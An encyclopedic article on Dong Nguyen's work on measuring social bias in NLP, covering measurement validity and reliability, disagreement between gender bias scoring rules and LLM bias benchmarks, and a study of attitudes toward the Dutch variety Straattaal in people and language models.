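# Dong Nguyen on measuring social bias and fairness in NLP systems

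## Who Dong Nguyen is and what it means to measure bias

Dong Nguyen is a computer scientist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, mostly where it overlaps with the social sciences. Part of her work concerns social bias in language technology, which is a system's tendency to associate groups of people with stereotypes or to serve some groups worse than others. Researchers usually report this bias as a number, which they use to compare systems and to judge whether an attempt to remove the bias has worked. Nguyen and various co-authors have studied how far these numbers can be trusted. They have asked whether different measures of the same bias agree, whether a measure captures the property it is named after, and whether its scores are closely related to harm to people.

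### Career and publications

Nguyen earned a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University and a PhD at the University of Twente, and was a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in the United Kingdom before joining Utrecht University, according to her Utrecht biography, *Dr. Dong Nguyen*. She has held a tenure-track post at Utrecht since May 2019 and heads the NLP and Society Lab. In 2019 she won an Early Career Award from the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW). She also won a Veni grant that year from the Dutch Research Council to study how neural networks can learn the social aspects of language use, according to her Utrecht research profile. She has since received a European Research Council Starting Grant for work on data diversity in NLP, as Utrecht's Centre for Digital Humanities announced.

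Nguyen is probably now an associate professor at Utrecht University. The university's staff directory gives her that title, but both biographical texts call her an assistant professor, as did the notice for her May 2024 lecture in Hamburg, *Social Perceptions of Language Variation* (Nguyen, 2024). A promotion after the lecture would explain the difference.

Dong Nguyen can be confused with Dennis Nguyen, an assistant professor at Utrecht University who studies how the public perceives datafication and automation. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Dong Nguyen's work under *Dong Nguyen 0002* to distinguish her from three people with the same name, at a South Korean institute, a Colorado company and Monash University in Australia.

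Her main publications on measurement, bias and social meaning are these, with the lead author first:

- 2020: *How we do things with words*, by Nguyen, Maria Liakata, Simon DeDeo, Jacob Eisenstein, David Mimno, Rebekah Tromble and Jane Winters (preprint 2019).
- 2021: *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, by Nguyen, Laura Rosseel and Jack Grieve.
- 2021: *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, by Yupei Du, Qixiang Fang and Nguyen.
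- 2021: *HateCheck*, by Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen, Nguyen, Zeerak Waseem, Helen Margetts and Janet Pierrehumbert.
- 2022: *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, by Qixiang Fang, Nguyen and Daniel Oberski.
- 2024: *Transforming Dutch*, by Goya van Boven, Yupei Du and Nguyen.
- 2025: *Collaborative Growth*, by Nguyen alone.
- 2026: *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, by Hedwig Oldenhof, Laura Rosseel, Anna Wegmann and Nguyen.

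Nguyen is first author of the three pieces that set out a method or a programme. Other people led the five empirical studies, so the results are not Nguyen's work alone. Several of those lead authors were doctoral students. The NLP and Society Lab lists Du, Fang and Wegmann among its PhD students, and Oberski as Fang's second adviser.

### From a property to a number

Gender bias is a construct, an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from data. Its operationalisation is the concrete procedure that turns it into a number. Jacobs and Wallach explain this step in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), presented at a conference on algorithmic fairness in 2021, using the example of a person's height, which seems to need no theory.

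It does need some. Height usually means the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head of someone standing upright. Hair and shoes do not normally count, but someone designing a doorway may want to include the shoes, and for a person in a wheelchair sitting height may matter more. These are decisions about the construct, and they come before anyone picks up a ruler. Then comes the measuring, with a ruler at a slight angle, marks that are too coarse, or a careless reader. Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th reading as

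$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where *h* is the true height and *ε* the measurement error in that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on the true height. If they lean one way, more readings do not help. Jacobs and Wallach give the case of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The error then depends on gender, and anyone who compared the heights of men and women from their profiles would find too large a gap.

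Suppose that a clinic measures every patient's height in the same thick-soled boots. A patient's readings on Monday and Friday agree to the millimetre. The procedure has high reliability, meaning that its results stay consistent when conditions that should not matter, such as the day of the week, change. But the boots add several centimetres to everyone, so as a measure of height in the ordinary sense the procedure lacks construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the error, because patients wear the boots every time, so someone has to examine what the number represents.

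Both kinds of failure have had consequences when the construct is less tangible than height. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model based on changes in students' test scores rated his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the swing alone was reason to doubt the score. A model that American health services used to pick patients for extra care had a different defect. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Costs are easy to record and are the same each time one looks them up, so a reliability check would not have revealed the defect. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only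 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from such mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation, and that computer scientists tend to miss them because they treat the two as the same thing. They propose using tests from the social sciences to assess validity, which they treat as a matter of degree and divide into seven aspects. The first six are whether the scores look plausible, whether the procedure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else, whether the scores agree with established measures of the same construct, whether they are distinct from measures of other constructs, whether they predict what they should, and whether they support what researchers already have good reason to believe. The seventh is the consequences of using the scores,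 including those for society.

Agreement between measures is called convergent validity, but two bias measures can agree and both be wrong. COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts arrests in place of crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool that does the same, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw. If two bias measures disagree, at least one of them fails to measure the construct, or they measure different constructs under the same name.

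Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. Du and colleagues, from Nguyen's group, added it to the framework by treating different bias formulas as raters of the same words.

### Operationalisation in text analysis

Nguyen and six co-authors set out similar concerns in *How we do things with words* a few months before Jacobs and Wallach, for a different audience. The paper came out of a workshop that Liakata and Nguyen organised at the Alan Turing Institute in 2017, and its authors include computer scientists, a political communication scholar and a historian. It covers the stages of a research project that uses computers to study social or cultural questions in text, from choosing the first question to interpreting the results.

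Its running example is a study of Reddit, an online discussion site that banned several forums for harassment in 2015. Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to know whether the ban had reduced hate speech on the rest of the site. They used a definition of hate speech from the European Court of Human Rights. An algorithm picked out words that distinguished the banned forums from similar forums that had stayed open, and the researchers removed by hand those that did not fit the definition: forum names, in-group jargon, and words such as *IQ* and *welfare*, which were common in hateful posts but had many other uses. They measured hate speech by the use of the remaining words, which fell after the ban.

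Nguyen and colleagues consider this work useful but its measure imperfect. They ask whether people had just found new ways to express hate. If so, the word count would fall even though the amount of hate speech had not, and the count alone would not show this.

The article borrows a distinction from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. A "background concept" is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term like hate speech, and a "systematized concept" is the one definition researchers adopt for a study. Researchers operationalise the concept only after choosing that definition, and they should keep asking, "Are we measuring what we intend to measure?" What is easy to count may not be important. Gender is one of the article's examples. NLP researchers had usually coded it as a binary variable and had only recently begun to question the practice.

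NLP researchers often report accuracy, the share of cases in which a program's label matches the label that people gave, as if it showed validity. The article suggests that accuracy may be better evidence of reliability than of validity when no objective fact decides the right label. People who label posts can share a misunderstanding, and a program that copies their labels will reproduce it. A program can also reach the right labels for the wrong reasons. In one set of tweets that experts had labelled for sexism, the name of an Australian television show was among the strongest signs of sexism because viewers often posted sexist comments about the contestants.

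### What bias measures examine

This work involves three kinds of system. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. An algorithm learns it from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect associations in the text. Caliskan and colleagues (2017) found that common embeddings placed career words closer to male names than to female names, and pleasant words closer to European-American names than to African-American ones. Du and colleagues take this early and much-cited result as their starting point. A classifier sorts texts into categories, such as abusive and harmless. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of writing and generates text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt.

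Intrinsic measures examine a model's representations or associations, such as whether the vector for *poetry* is closer to *mother* than to *father*. Extrinsic measures examine behaviour on a task, such as how often a classifier labels harmless posts from one group as abusive. Researchers can use both kinds on an LLM, by asking it which words go with which names or by giving it a task and examining the result. The 2021 study of gender bias in embeddings and the word association test in the Straattaal study are intrinsic. HateCheck, which tests hate speech classifiers, and the Dutch study of non-binary pronouns are extrinsic.

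Intrinsic measures are less directly connected to harm than extrinsic ones. The closeness of two vectors can lead to someone losing a job only if a system uses those vectors to make or inform a decision. Both kinds of measure depend on the examples that the researcher chose to test.

### Language as a social signal

Most of the measurement theory above could apply to any field that studies abstract things, but Nguyen's programme also draws on sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies across society. *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, surveys computational linguists' work on sociolinguistic themes. They thought that large-scale methods could complement sociolinguistic studies, and that sociolinguists could challenge assumptions that computational linguists took for granted.

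The key concept is social meaning, which is what a way of speaking conveys about the speaker. "I left the diapers in the trunk" and "I left the nappies in the boot" have the same referential meaning because they describe the same event, but the first speaker is probably American and the second British. In their 2021 paper, Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve argue that NLP researchers had largely overlooked social meaning. This kind of meaning can be very local, and it also depends on context. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off the American coast, the linguist William Labov found that fishermen who opposed tourism from the mainland pronounced the vowels in *right* and *house* differently from islanders who looked towards the mainland. In experiments by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler, listeners found a speaker knowledgeable for saying *coming* when they believed he was a professor, and for saying *comin*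 when they believed he was an experienced professional.

NLP practitioners often normalise text before analysing it, for example by changing *doin* to *doing*. This reduces errors in programs built for standard language, but it also removes the spelling's social signal. Training a model to give both spellings nearly the same vector has the same effect. The three authors argue that the two forms should have different representations when social meaning matters to the task.

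This matters for bias in two ways, and addressing one can worsen the other. Tools made for standard varieties tend to work worse on other varieties, even in basic tasks such as identifying the language of a text, which puts people who write in those varieties at a disadvantage. Training models to handle more variation would probably help, but a model that learns what a way of writing suggests about the writer can also learn people's prejudices about the writer. One reason Oldenhof and colleagues give for studying such associations in LLMs is that they may influence a model's behaviour and contribute to biased outputs. The same association can be knowledge in one use and bias in another, and a score for its strength is not enough to tell which it is.

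Measuring social meaning is itself hard. In 2021 the field had no evaluation datasets for it, and sociolinguists had worked mostly on pronunciation and much less on words or spelling. Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve proposed adapting the experiments in which listeners judge accents so that readers could judge written language. In *Collaborative Growth*, Nguyen extended the case for joint work to LLMs. She argues that sociolinguists, who might use the models in their research, also have a crucial part to play in developing them. The Straattaal study is joint work of this kind. Rosseel, who studies language attitudes at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, co-wrote it, and the team gave closely matched tasks to Dutch speakers and language models.

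## Whether gender bias measures agree with one another

To measure whether a word embedding associates *poetry* with women, a researcher can choose from several formulas and dozens of gendered word pairs. Earlier studies had found that using a different pair, or even capitalising the target word, could change the size and direction of the score. In 2021 Du and colleagues tested the consistency of such scores more systematically. Retraining the embedding made little difference to most scores, but three popular formulas often gave results that were inconsistent with one another.

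### Three scoring rules

To score a target word *w*, the researcher picks a gender base pair made up of a masculine word *m* and a feminine word *f*, such as father/mother. A scoring rule then computes a number from the three words' vectors. Under all three rules below, a positive score means the target word leans masculine and a negative score means it leans feminine.

DB/WA (Direct Bias / Word Association) compares directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The rule subtracts one cosine from another:

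$$\text{DB/WA} = \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{m}) - \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{f})$$

RIPA (Relational Inner Product Association) takes the difference between the two gendered vectors, scales it to length 1, and measures how far *w* extends in that direction:

$$\text{RIPA} = \vec{w} \cdot \frac{\vec{m} - \vec{f}}{\lVert \vec{m} - \vec{f} \rVert}$$

NBM (Neighbourhood Bias Metric) uses the 100 words whose vectors are nearest to *w*. It labels each neighbour masculine or feminine by its DB/WA score and compares the two counts:

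$$\text{NBM} = \frac{\text{masculine neighbours} - \text{feminine neighbours}}{100}$$

A word with 60 masculine and 40 feminine neighbours scores 0.2. A slightly masculine neighbour counts as much as a strongly masculine one.

These rules can give the same word scores with opposite signs. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let *w* = (1, 1.5), *m* = (2, 0) and *f* = (0, 1). The cosine of *w* with *m* is about 0.55 and with *f* about 0.83, so DB/WA is about -0.28 and the word counts as feminine. For RIPA, the difference *m* - *f* is (2, -1), which has length √5. Its dot product with *w* is 2 - 1.5 = 0.5, so RIPA is 0.5/√5, or about +0.22, and the word counts as masculine.

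The signs differ because *m* is twice as long as *f*. DB/WA ignores length, but RIPA subtracts the vectors without first making them equally long. If *m* were (1, 0), RIPA would be about -0.35 and the two scores would have the same sign. Vector length tends to vary with how often a word occurs, so a RIPA score could partly depend on how common *father* and *mother* are in the training text.

### Three kinds of reliability

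Du and colleagues borrowed three tests of reliability from measurement theory. In each, they changed one condition and checked whether the scores held.

| Kind of reliability | What changes | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random seed used to train the embedding | Intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1) |
| Inter-rater consistency | The scoring rule | Intraclass correlation, ICC(3,1) |
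| Internal consistency | The target words for one concept, or the gender base pairs | Cronbach's alpha |

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, so two embeddings trained on the same text with different seeds will have somewhat different vectors. Treating scoring rules as raters compares them to people who mark the same essays. If they measure the same thing, their marks should rise and fall together.

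The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a grid with the things to be scored in the rows and the raters in the columns. For *s* scoring rules, the formula is

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (s-1)\,MS_E}$$

where *MS*<sub>R</sub> reflects how much the row averages differ and *MS*<sub>E</sub> reflects the variation left over once row and column averages are accounted for. If the raters' scores move together exactly, nothing is left over and the ICC is 1. If the rows differ no more than the leftover variation would produce, it is 0. Du and colleagues follow a common guideline that calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

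The numbers in brackets identify the version of the ICC. ICC(2,1) treats the seeds as a sample of all possible seeds, while ICC(3,1) treats the three scoring rules as the only ones of interest. If one rule always gave a score 0.1 higher than another, ICC(2,1) would count the offset as disagreement and ICC(3,1) would ignore it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a difference between them reveals a systematic error. Du and colleagues used ICC(3,1) for the scoring rules, so a constant offset cannot explain the low agreement they found.

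Cronbach's alpha applies to a set of items that researchers intend to combine, such as eight words about the arts. For *t* items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{t}{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of one item's scores and σ<sub>X</sub>² is the variance of their sum. Unrelated items give an alpha of 0, and items that vary in lockstep give 1. Researchers usually accept 0.7 or more. Alpha also rises with the number of items. A review of dementia scales, *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, cites a case in which the same weak average correlation between items gives an alpha of 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18. A set of 23 base pairs can therefore reach 0.7 more easily than a set of eight words.

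### What Du and colleagues tested

The team trained embeddings on a year of posts and replies from each of two Reddit forums, r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used both skip-gram with negative sampling, which learns vectors by predicting the words that surround each word, and GloVe, which learns them from counts of words that occur together. They trained each of the six combinations of text and algorithm with 32 seeds, producing 192 embeddings.

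They took 23 gender base pairs from earlier studies, including he/she, john/mary and uncles/aunts. They used five lists of target words: 320 occupations, 76 occupations, 230 adjectives, 10,000 common English words, and the full vocabulary of each body of text. To measure internal consistency, they used six queries, each a group of eight words for one concept: *math*, *science*, *career*, *family* and two versions of *arts*.

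Most words and base pairs had an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.6 across random seeds, whichever scoring rule the team used. Rare words had less consistent scores. In the skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words had an ICC below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 words in the full vocabulary. Singular base pairs such as boy/girl were usually more stable than plural ones such as boys/girls. Researchers should check rare words before drawing conclusions from them.

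Internal consistency was also acceptable for most queries and for the set of base pairs, but it depended on the text. The *math* query had a high and steady alpha on r/AskScience, but on r/AskHistorians its alpha was low and varied widely with the algorithm and scoring rule. A word list that works in one corpus may therefore fail in another.

Du and colleagues take a high alpha as a sign that the words in a query probably measure bias in the same concept. This is limited evidence because they calculated alpha across base pairs, so a high value means that the words' scores rise and fall together when the base pair changes. *Poetry* could still lean feminine on average while *sculpture* leans masculine.

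Agreement between scoring rules, measured by the ICC, was low for most target words and most base pairs in all three bodies of text and with both algorithms. The authors suggest that the rules may measure very different aspects of gender bias.

### How scores can correlate and still disagree

The same paper reports high Pearson correlations between the rules "for target words": 0.92 between DB/WA and RIPA, 0.90 between DB/WA and NBM, and 0.84 between RIPA and NBM. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. The ICC is low even though these correlations are high, probably because the two statistics compare different things.

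The ICC is calculated separately for each target word, from the word's scores for 23 base pairs under three rules. It shows whether the rules' scores change in the same way when the base pair changes and the word stays the same. The paper does not specify how the correlations are calculated, but they are most likely taken across words, with each word's score averaged over base pairs. In the invented scores below, two rules agree perfectly in one of these senses and not at all in the other.

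| Target word | Gender base pair | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| nurse | he/she | -0.30 | -0.20 |
| nurse | father/mother | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| nurse | uncle/aunt | -0.20 | -0.30 |
| engineer | he/she | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| engineer | father/mother | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| engineer | uncle/aunt | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both rules give *nurse* an average of -0.25 and *engineer* an average of 0.25, so the correlation across words is perfect. But the base pair that scores *nurse* as most feminine under one rule scores it as least feminine under the other. The ICC for *nurse* is -1, the lowest value possible with two raters.

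This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ICC was also low for base pairs, where the grid has a row for each target word and the statistic does compare words. Scale may account for part of the difference. If one rule's scores were always five times another's, the correlation would be 1 but ICC(3,1) would be only 0.38. RIPA scores grow with the length of the target word's vector and DB/WA scores do not, so the two sets of scores can easily differ in spread. Du and colleagues say that rules should agree in sign and "normalised magnitude", but their equations include no rescaling step. Averaging over 23 base pairs would also smooth out quirks that appear when comparing with a single pair.

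On this reading, a study that only ranks occupations from most feminine to most masculine would probably get a similar order from any of the three rules. But a study that reports the size of a word's bias, or relies on a single base pair, could not safely substitute one rule for another. Even a correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variance unshared, which is enough for words near zero to change sign. NBM also uses DB/WA to label the neighbours, so the correlation between the two does not independently confirm either.

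### The influence of the embedding algorithm

Du and colleagues then used multilevel regression to find out why some words had more reliable scores than others. This method accounts for the similarity between scores from the same algorithm or the same text.

The choice of algorithm explained 43% of the variance in agreement between scoring rules. Word-level features, such as frequency, number of senses and part of speech, together explained about 6%, and the training text about 3%. Nearly half remained unexplained. For stability across seeds, word-level features and the scoring rule explained 33% of the variance and the algorithm 18%. The best predictor of stability was how much a word's vector moved between training runs.

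So a researcher can't fix disagreement between rules just by dropping awkward words. The 43% is a rough figure because it comes from only two algorithms. The team ran each with its default settings, under which GloVe considered 15 words on either side of a target and skip-gram considered five. The measured effect of the algorithm therefore includes differences in settings, and the team warns that the results do not show which algorithm is more reliable. In a smaller check with skip-gram on r/AskHistorians, shorter vectors and fewer training passes changed the values but not the overall pattern.

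The paper also acknowledges that it studies only gender bias and that its base pairs treat gender as binary. It tests only static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears, and leaves tests of validity to future studies. It cautions that ICC and alpha values are often hard to interpret, and calls for work on how NLP researchers should use them.

### From word vectors to language models

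Models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence, so researchers who wanted to measure bias in them had to put the word into a sentence first. They usually chose templates that were meant to carry no meaning, such as "This is the ___." Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested whether the choice of template mattered in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*.

Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions and scored the gender bias of each set with different templates. If the templates were neutral, they should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but some correlations between templates were weak and a few were negative. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores were slightly negatively correlated. Results were more stable when the researchers used the vector of the target word instead of one that represents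 the whole sentence. They concluded that many parts of these measures were incompatible, and advised against measures that rely directly on embeddings.

Generative models led to prompt-based measures, in which a program scores the text a model writes about different groups. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, applied three of these measures, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, to ten models from the GPT-2 generation and somewhat later. The average correlation between the measures was 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. The team raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.98 by rewording the prompts and selecting the combinations that agreed best. The increase shows how much the prompts matter, but it is poor evidence that the measures capture the same thing, because searching many combinations for agreement across only ten models can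 easily produce some by chance.

### Several measures on the same LLMs

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared three methods of measuring bias on five LLMs. The first, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. In the second, an LLM judge rated answers to loaded questions. The third compared the emotional tone of what a model wrote about different groups. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL ranked first on the judge's ratings and last on tone. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers compared the rankings by eye and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models tested.

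A larger experiment separates the effect of the task from the effect of the content. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight recent LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 200 stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. Each stereotype appeared in four styles of task modelled on existing tests. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, the model that looked less biased in one style looked more biased in another. In five of those pairs, the reversal was too large to be explained by the choice of stereotypes.

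Rewording a question had less effect. Across five equivalent wordings, 17% of the models' answers to individual statements changed at least once. Four of the wordings still produced almost the same ranking of the models, and the fifth changed the positions of some models in the middle. Some of the answer changes were unrelated to wording. In a matched comparison, 10.5% of answers changed across three wordings, and 6.3% changed when the identical question was asked three times. That comparison resembles a check of test-retest reliability, and the four task styles play a role similar to Du and colleagues' scoring rules.

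Gan and colleagues also found that spreading responses across prompt templates reduces error without requiring more data. With 200 responses per model from a single template, the bias score differed from the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points. With 200 responses spread at random across templates and statements, it differed by 1.9 points, and the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 21% to 5%. The average over all the templates is only a reference point, not the true amount of bias.

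There is also evidence of agreement. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces BiasLens, a measure based on a model's internal representations. On two versions of Google's Gemma 2, its scores correlated at 0.79 and 0.73 with those of SEAT, a sentence-based successor to the word embedding tests. The comparison included only occupations for which SEAT had found significant bias, which leaves out the doubtful cases where measures are most likely to disagree. It also compared occupations within one model at a time, so, as with the correlations in Du and colleagues' paper, the measures may agree about which words are most gendered and still disagree about which model is most biased.

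### Whether disagreement means error

A common reply is that the measures disagree because they capture different kinds of bias. If so, low agreement is not a cause for concern. For example, Zayed and colleagues note that BOLD's gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also covers non-binary and transgender people. A model could treat actors and actresses evenly but treat non-binary and transgender people badly.

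Some recent results fit this view. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether models explicitly agreed with Nepali stereotypes and whether they reproduced them when completing a text. The two scores had a weak and often negative correlation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six LLMs for anti-Muslim bias and compared scores for individual prompts under different conditions. Scores for direct completion of a text correlated at 0.61 with scores when the model reasoned step by step, but at only 0.34 with scores when it acted as an agent. Agreeing with a statement, completing a sentence and making a decision are different behaviours, and a model may be more biased in some than in others.

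In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 tests of ability and safety. Correlations between the rankings from different bias tests were often close to zero or negative. If the tests of gender and racial bias captured the biases they are named after, two gender tests should agree more with each other than with a race test. Instead, the gender and race versions of the same test gave similar rankings, while gender tests of different designs did not.

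A test's format therefore seems to affect a model's rank more than the group the test is about. Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof that the tests are bad, since bias may have several dimensions that need not correlate. Each design may also capture its own kind of biased behaviour. If so, "gender bias" is too broad a name for any one score, and a developer who reports a single test leaves most of the construct unmeasured.

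## Whether bias tests measure what they claim to measure

Agreement between bias measures is only one kind of evidence for construct validity, and two measures can agree because they share a flaw. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) regard Du and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules as a test of convergent validity, not of reliability between raters. Nguyen's group has since looked for other kinds of evidence, first for text embeddings and most recently for a word association test that researchers use to detect implicit bias in LLMs.

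### Validity tests for text embeddings

Social scientists use text embeddings, which represent whole sentences as vectors, to study subjects such as personality and suicide risk. In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022), Fang, Nguyen and Oberski asked whether these vectors represent what researchers assume they do. They treated a person's understanding of a survey question as the construct and the question's vector as the operationalisation. Oberski proposed the project, Fang designed and carried it out, and Nguyen and Oberski supervised.

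The usual validity checks compare one score with another, but an embedding is a vector of hundreds of numbers, none of which has a known meaning. The team therefore wrote 5,436 questions from templates, so that many pairs differed in only one respect. A question about the state of health services had one counterpart about medical services, one about religious services, and others that put the same question in a different form. The team used these questions to compare seven embedding models. The simplest, fastText and GloVe, average the vectors of a question's words. The others were two versions of BERT, two of Sentence-BERT (a variant trained to compare sentences) and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

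To test content validity, or how fully a measure covers its construct, Fang and colleagues chose four properties of a survey question: its length, its grammatical form, its specific subject and its basic type, such as an evaluation or a feeling. They trained a simple classifier to predict each property from the question's vector, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on random word vectors. Because length was correlated with the other three properties, they tested those on questions whose lengths did not appear in the training data. Vectors from all seven models contained information about the specific subject, which the classifier predicted with 71% to 93% accuracy, compared with at most 55% for random vectors. For basic type, no model's vectors gave better accuracy than random ones, and accuracy was at most 20%.

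Convergent validity requires questions about similar things to have similar vectors, and discriminant validity requires questions about different things to have different ones. Fang and colleagues tested both at once by checking whether *health services* was closer to *medical services* than to *religious services*. Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder passed this kind of test in at least 95% of cases, while the other models did not pass consistently. These models also did well when the matching question had a different form and the mismatched one had the same form, which should have made the task harder.

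The team checked predictive validity with 94 questions that 2,204 people in the United Kingdom had answered in the European Social Survey. They trained a model on most of the questions and used it to predict each person's answers to the rest from the question's vector and the person's background. Guessing each person's average answer gave a correlation of 0.19 with the real answers. BERT vectors did best, at 0.41, but random word vectors reached about 0.33 with the same prediction method, so most of the improvement did not depend on anything the embeddings had learned about meaning.

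The BERT version that predicted answers best had failed the similarity test. Fang and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity may be a poor way to compare BERT vectors. An embedding can also suit one purpose but not another, so a single test could have led a researcher to choose the wrong model. Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder did best overall, but this result covers only these questions, and the team judged for itself which subjects were similar.

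Nguyen has raised the same concern about measures unrelated to social bias. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) examined how much a model's behaviour varies when researchers train it further on a small task with different random seeds. The usual measure is the spread of accuracy scores, which is zero for two models that each get a different half of the answers right. Du and Nguyen tested seven measures and found good validity in all but one. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024) applied methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, to a mathematics test for eighth-graders. The results differed from those of ordinary benchmarking, but Nguyen and co-authors concede that a test validated only on people may not measure the same ability in an LLM. In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity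 in NLP* (2025), Nguyen and Esther Ploeger call for better and broader measures of dataset diversity.

### Measuring attitudes to Straattaal

Straattaal, or "street language", is a Dutch urban variety that developed in communities with migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles. It mixes Dutch with words from other languages, such as *doekoe* (money), from the Surinamese language Sranan. Earlier research found that people associate it with young, urban, lower-class men with a migration background. Such associations are called language attitudes, and Oldenhof and colleagues compared them in Dutch speakers and LLMs.

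Sociolinguists distinguish explicit attitudes, which come from deliberate thought, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically. The two can differ, partly because people tend to give socially acceptable answers. To measure implicit attitudes, the team used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. Words and names appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys. In one part, Straattaal words share a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira, and Standard Dutch words share the other with names such as Martijn and Laura. In another part, the names swap keys. Someone who associates Straattaal with people with a migration background should be faster and make fewer mistakes in the first arrangement.

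The result is a D-score between -2 and 2, which is essentially the difference in average response time between the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times. The division keeps people from getting high scores just because they respond slowly. The mean D-score of the 83 participants was 0.99, which indicates a strong association in the expected direction. Straattaal users and non-users did not differ significantly, but 21 people gave inconsistent answers about whether they used it, which left only 20 users and 42 non-users to compare.

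Participants reported their explicit attitudes by rating Straattaal and Standard Dutch separately on 100-point scales. On the scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background", Straattaal scored 45 points higher on average than Standard Dutch. Participants also rated it much more negatively.

The IAT depends on response times, so the team gave LLMs a different test. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, had introduced the LLM Word Association Test as an adaptation of the IAT. In the Straattaal version, the prompt contains two names, such as Ayoub and Dennis, and a shuffled list of Straattaal and Standard Dutch words. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

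$$\text{score} = \frac{S_A}{S_A + D_A} + \frac{D_B}{S_B + D_B} - 1$$

where *S*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>A</sub> are the numbers of Straattaal and Standard Dutch words that the model assigns to Ayoub, and *S*<sub>B</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers it assigns to Dennis. Suppose there are six words of each kind. If Ayoub gets five Straattaal words and one Standard Dutch word, and Dennis gets the rest, the score is 5/6 + 5/6 - 1, or 0.67. A complete stereotypical split scores 1 and an even split scores 0.

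The team used 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents, with several versions of the prompt. Some named the language varieties and the groups, and some told the model to answer as a Straattaal user or a non-user. The team also gave the models a slightly changed version of the human rating task. The table shows each model's average word association score and the difference between its two ratings for migration background.

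| Model | Word association score | Rating difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude-4.5-sonnet | 0.87 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 49.6 |
| Llama-4-maverick | 0.67 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.48 | -2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.41 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | -17.5 |

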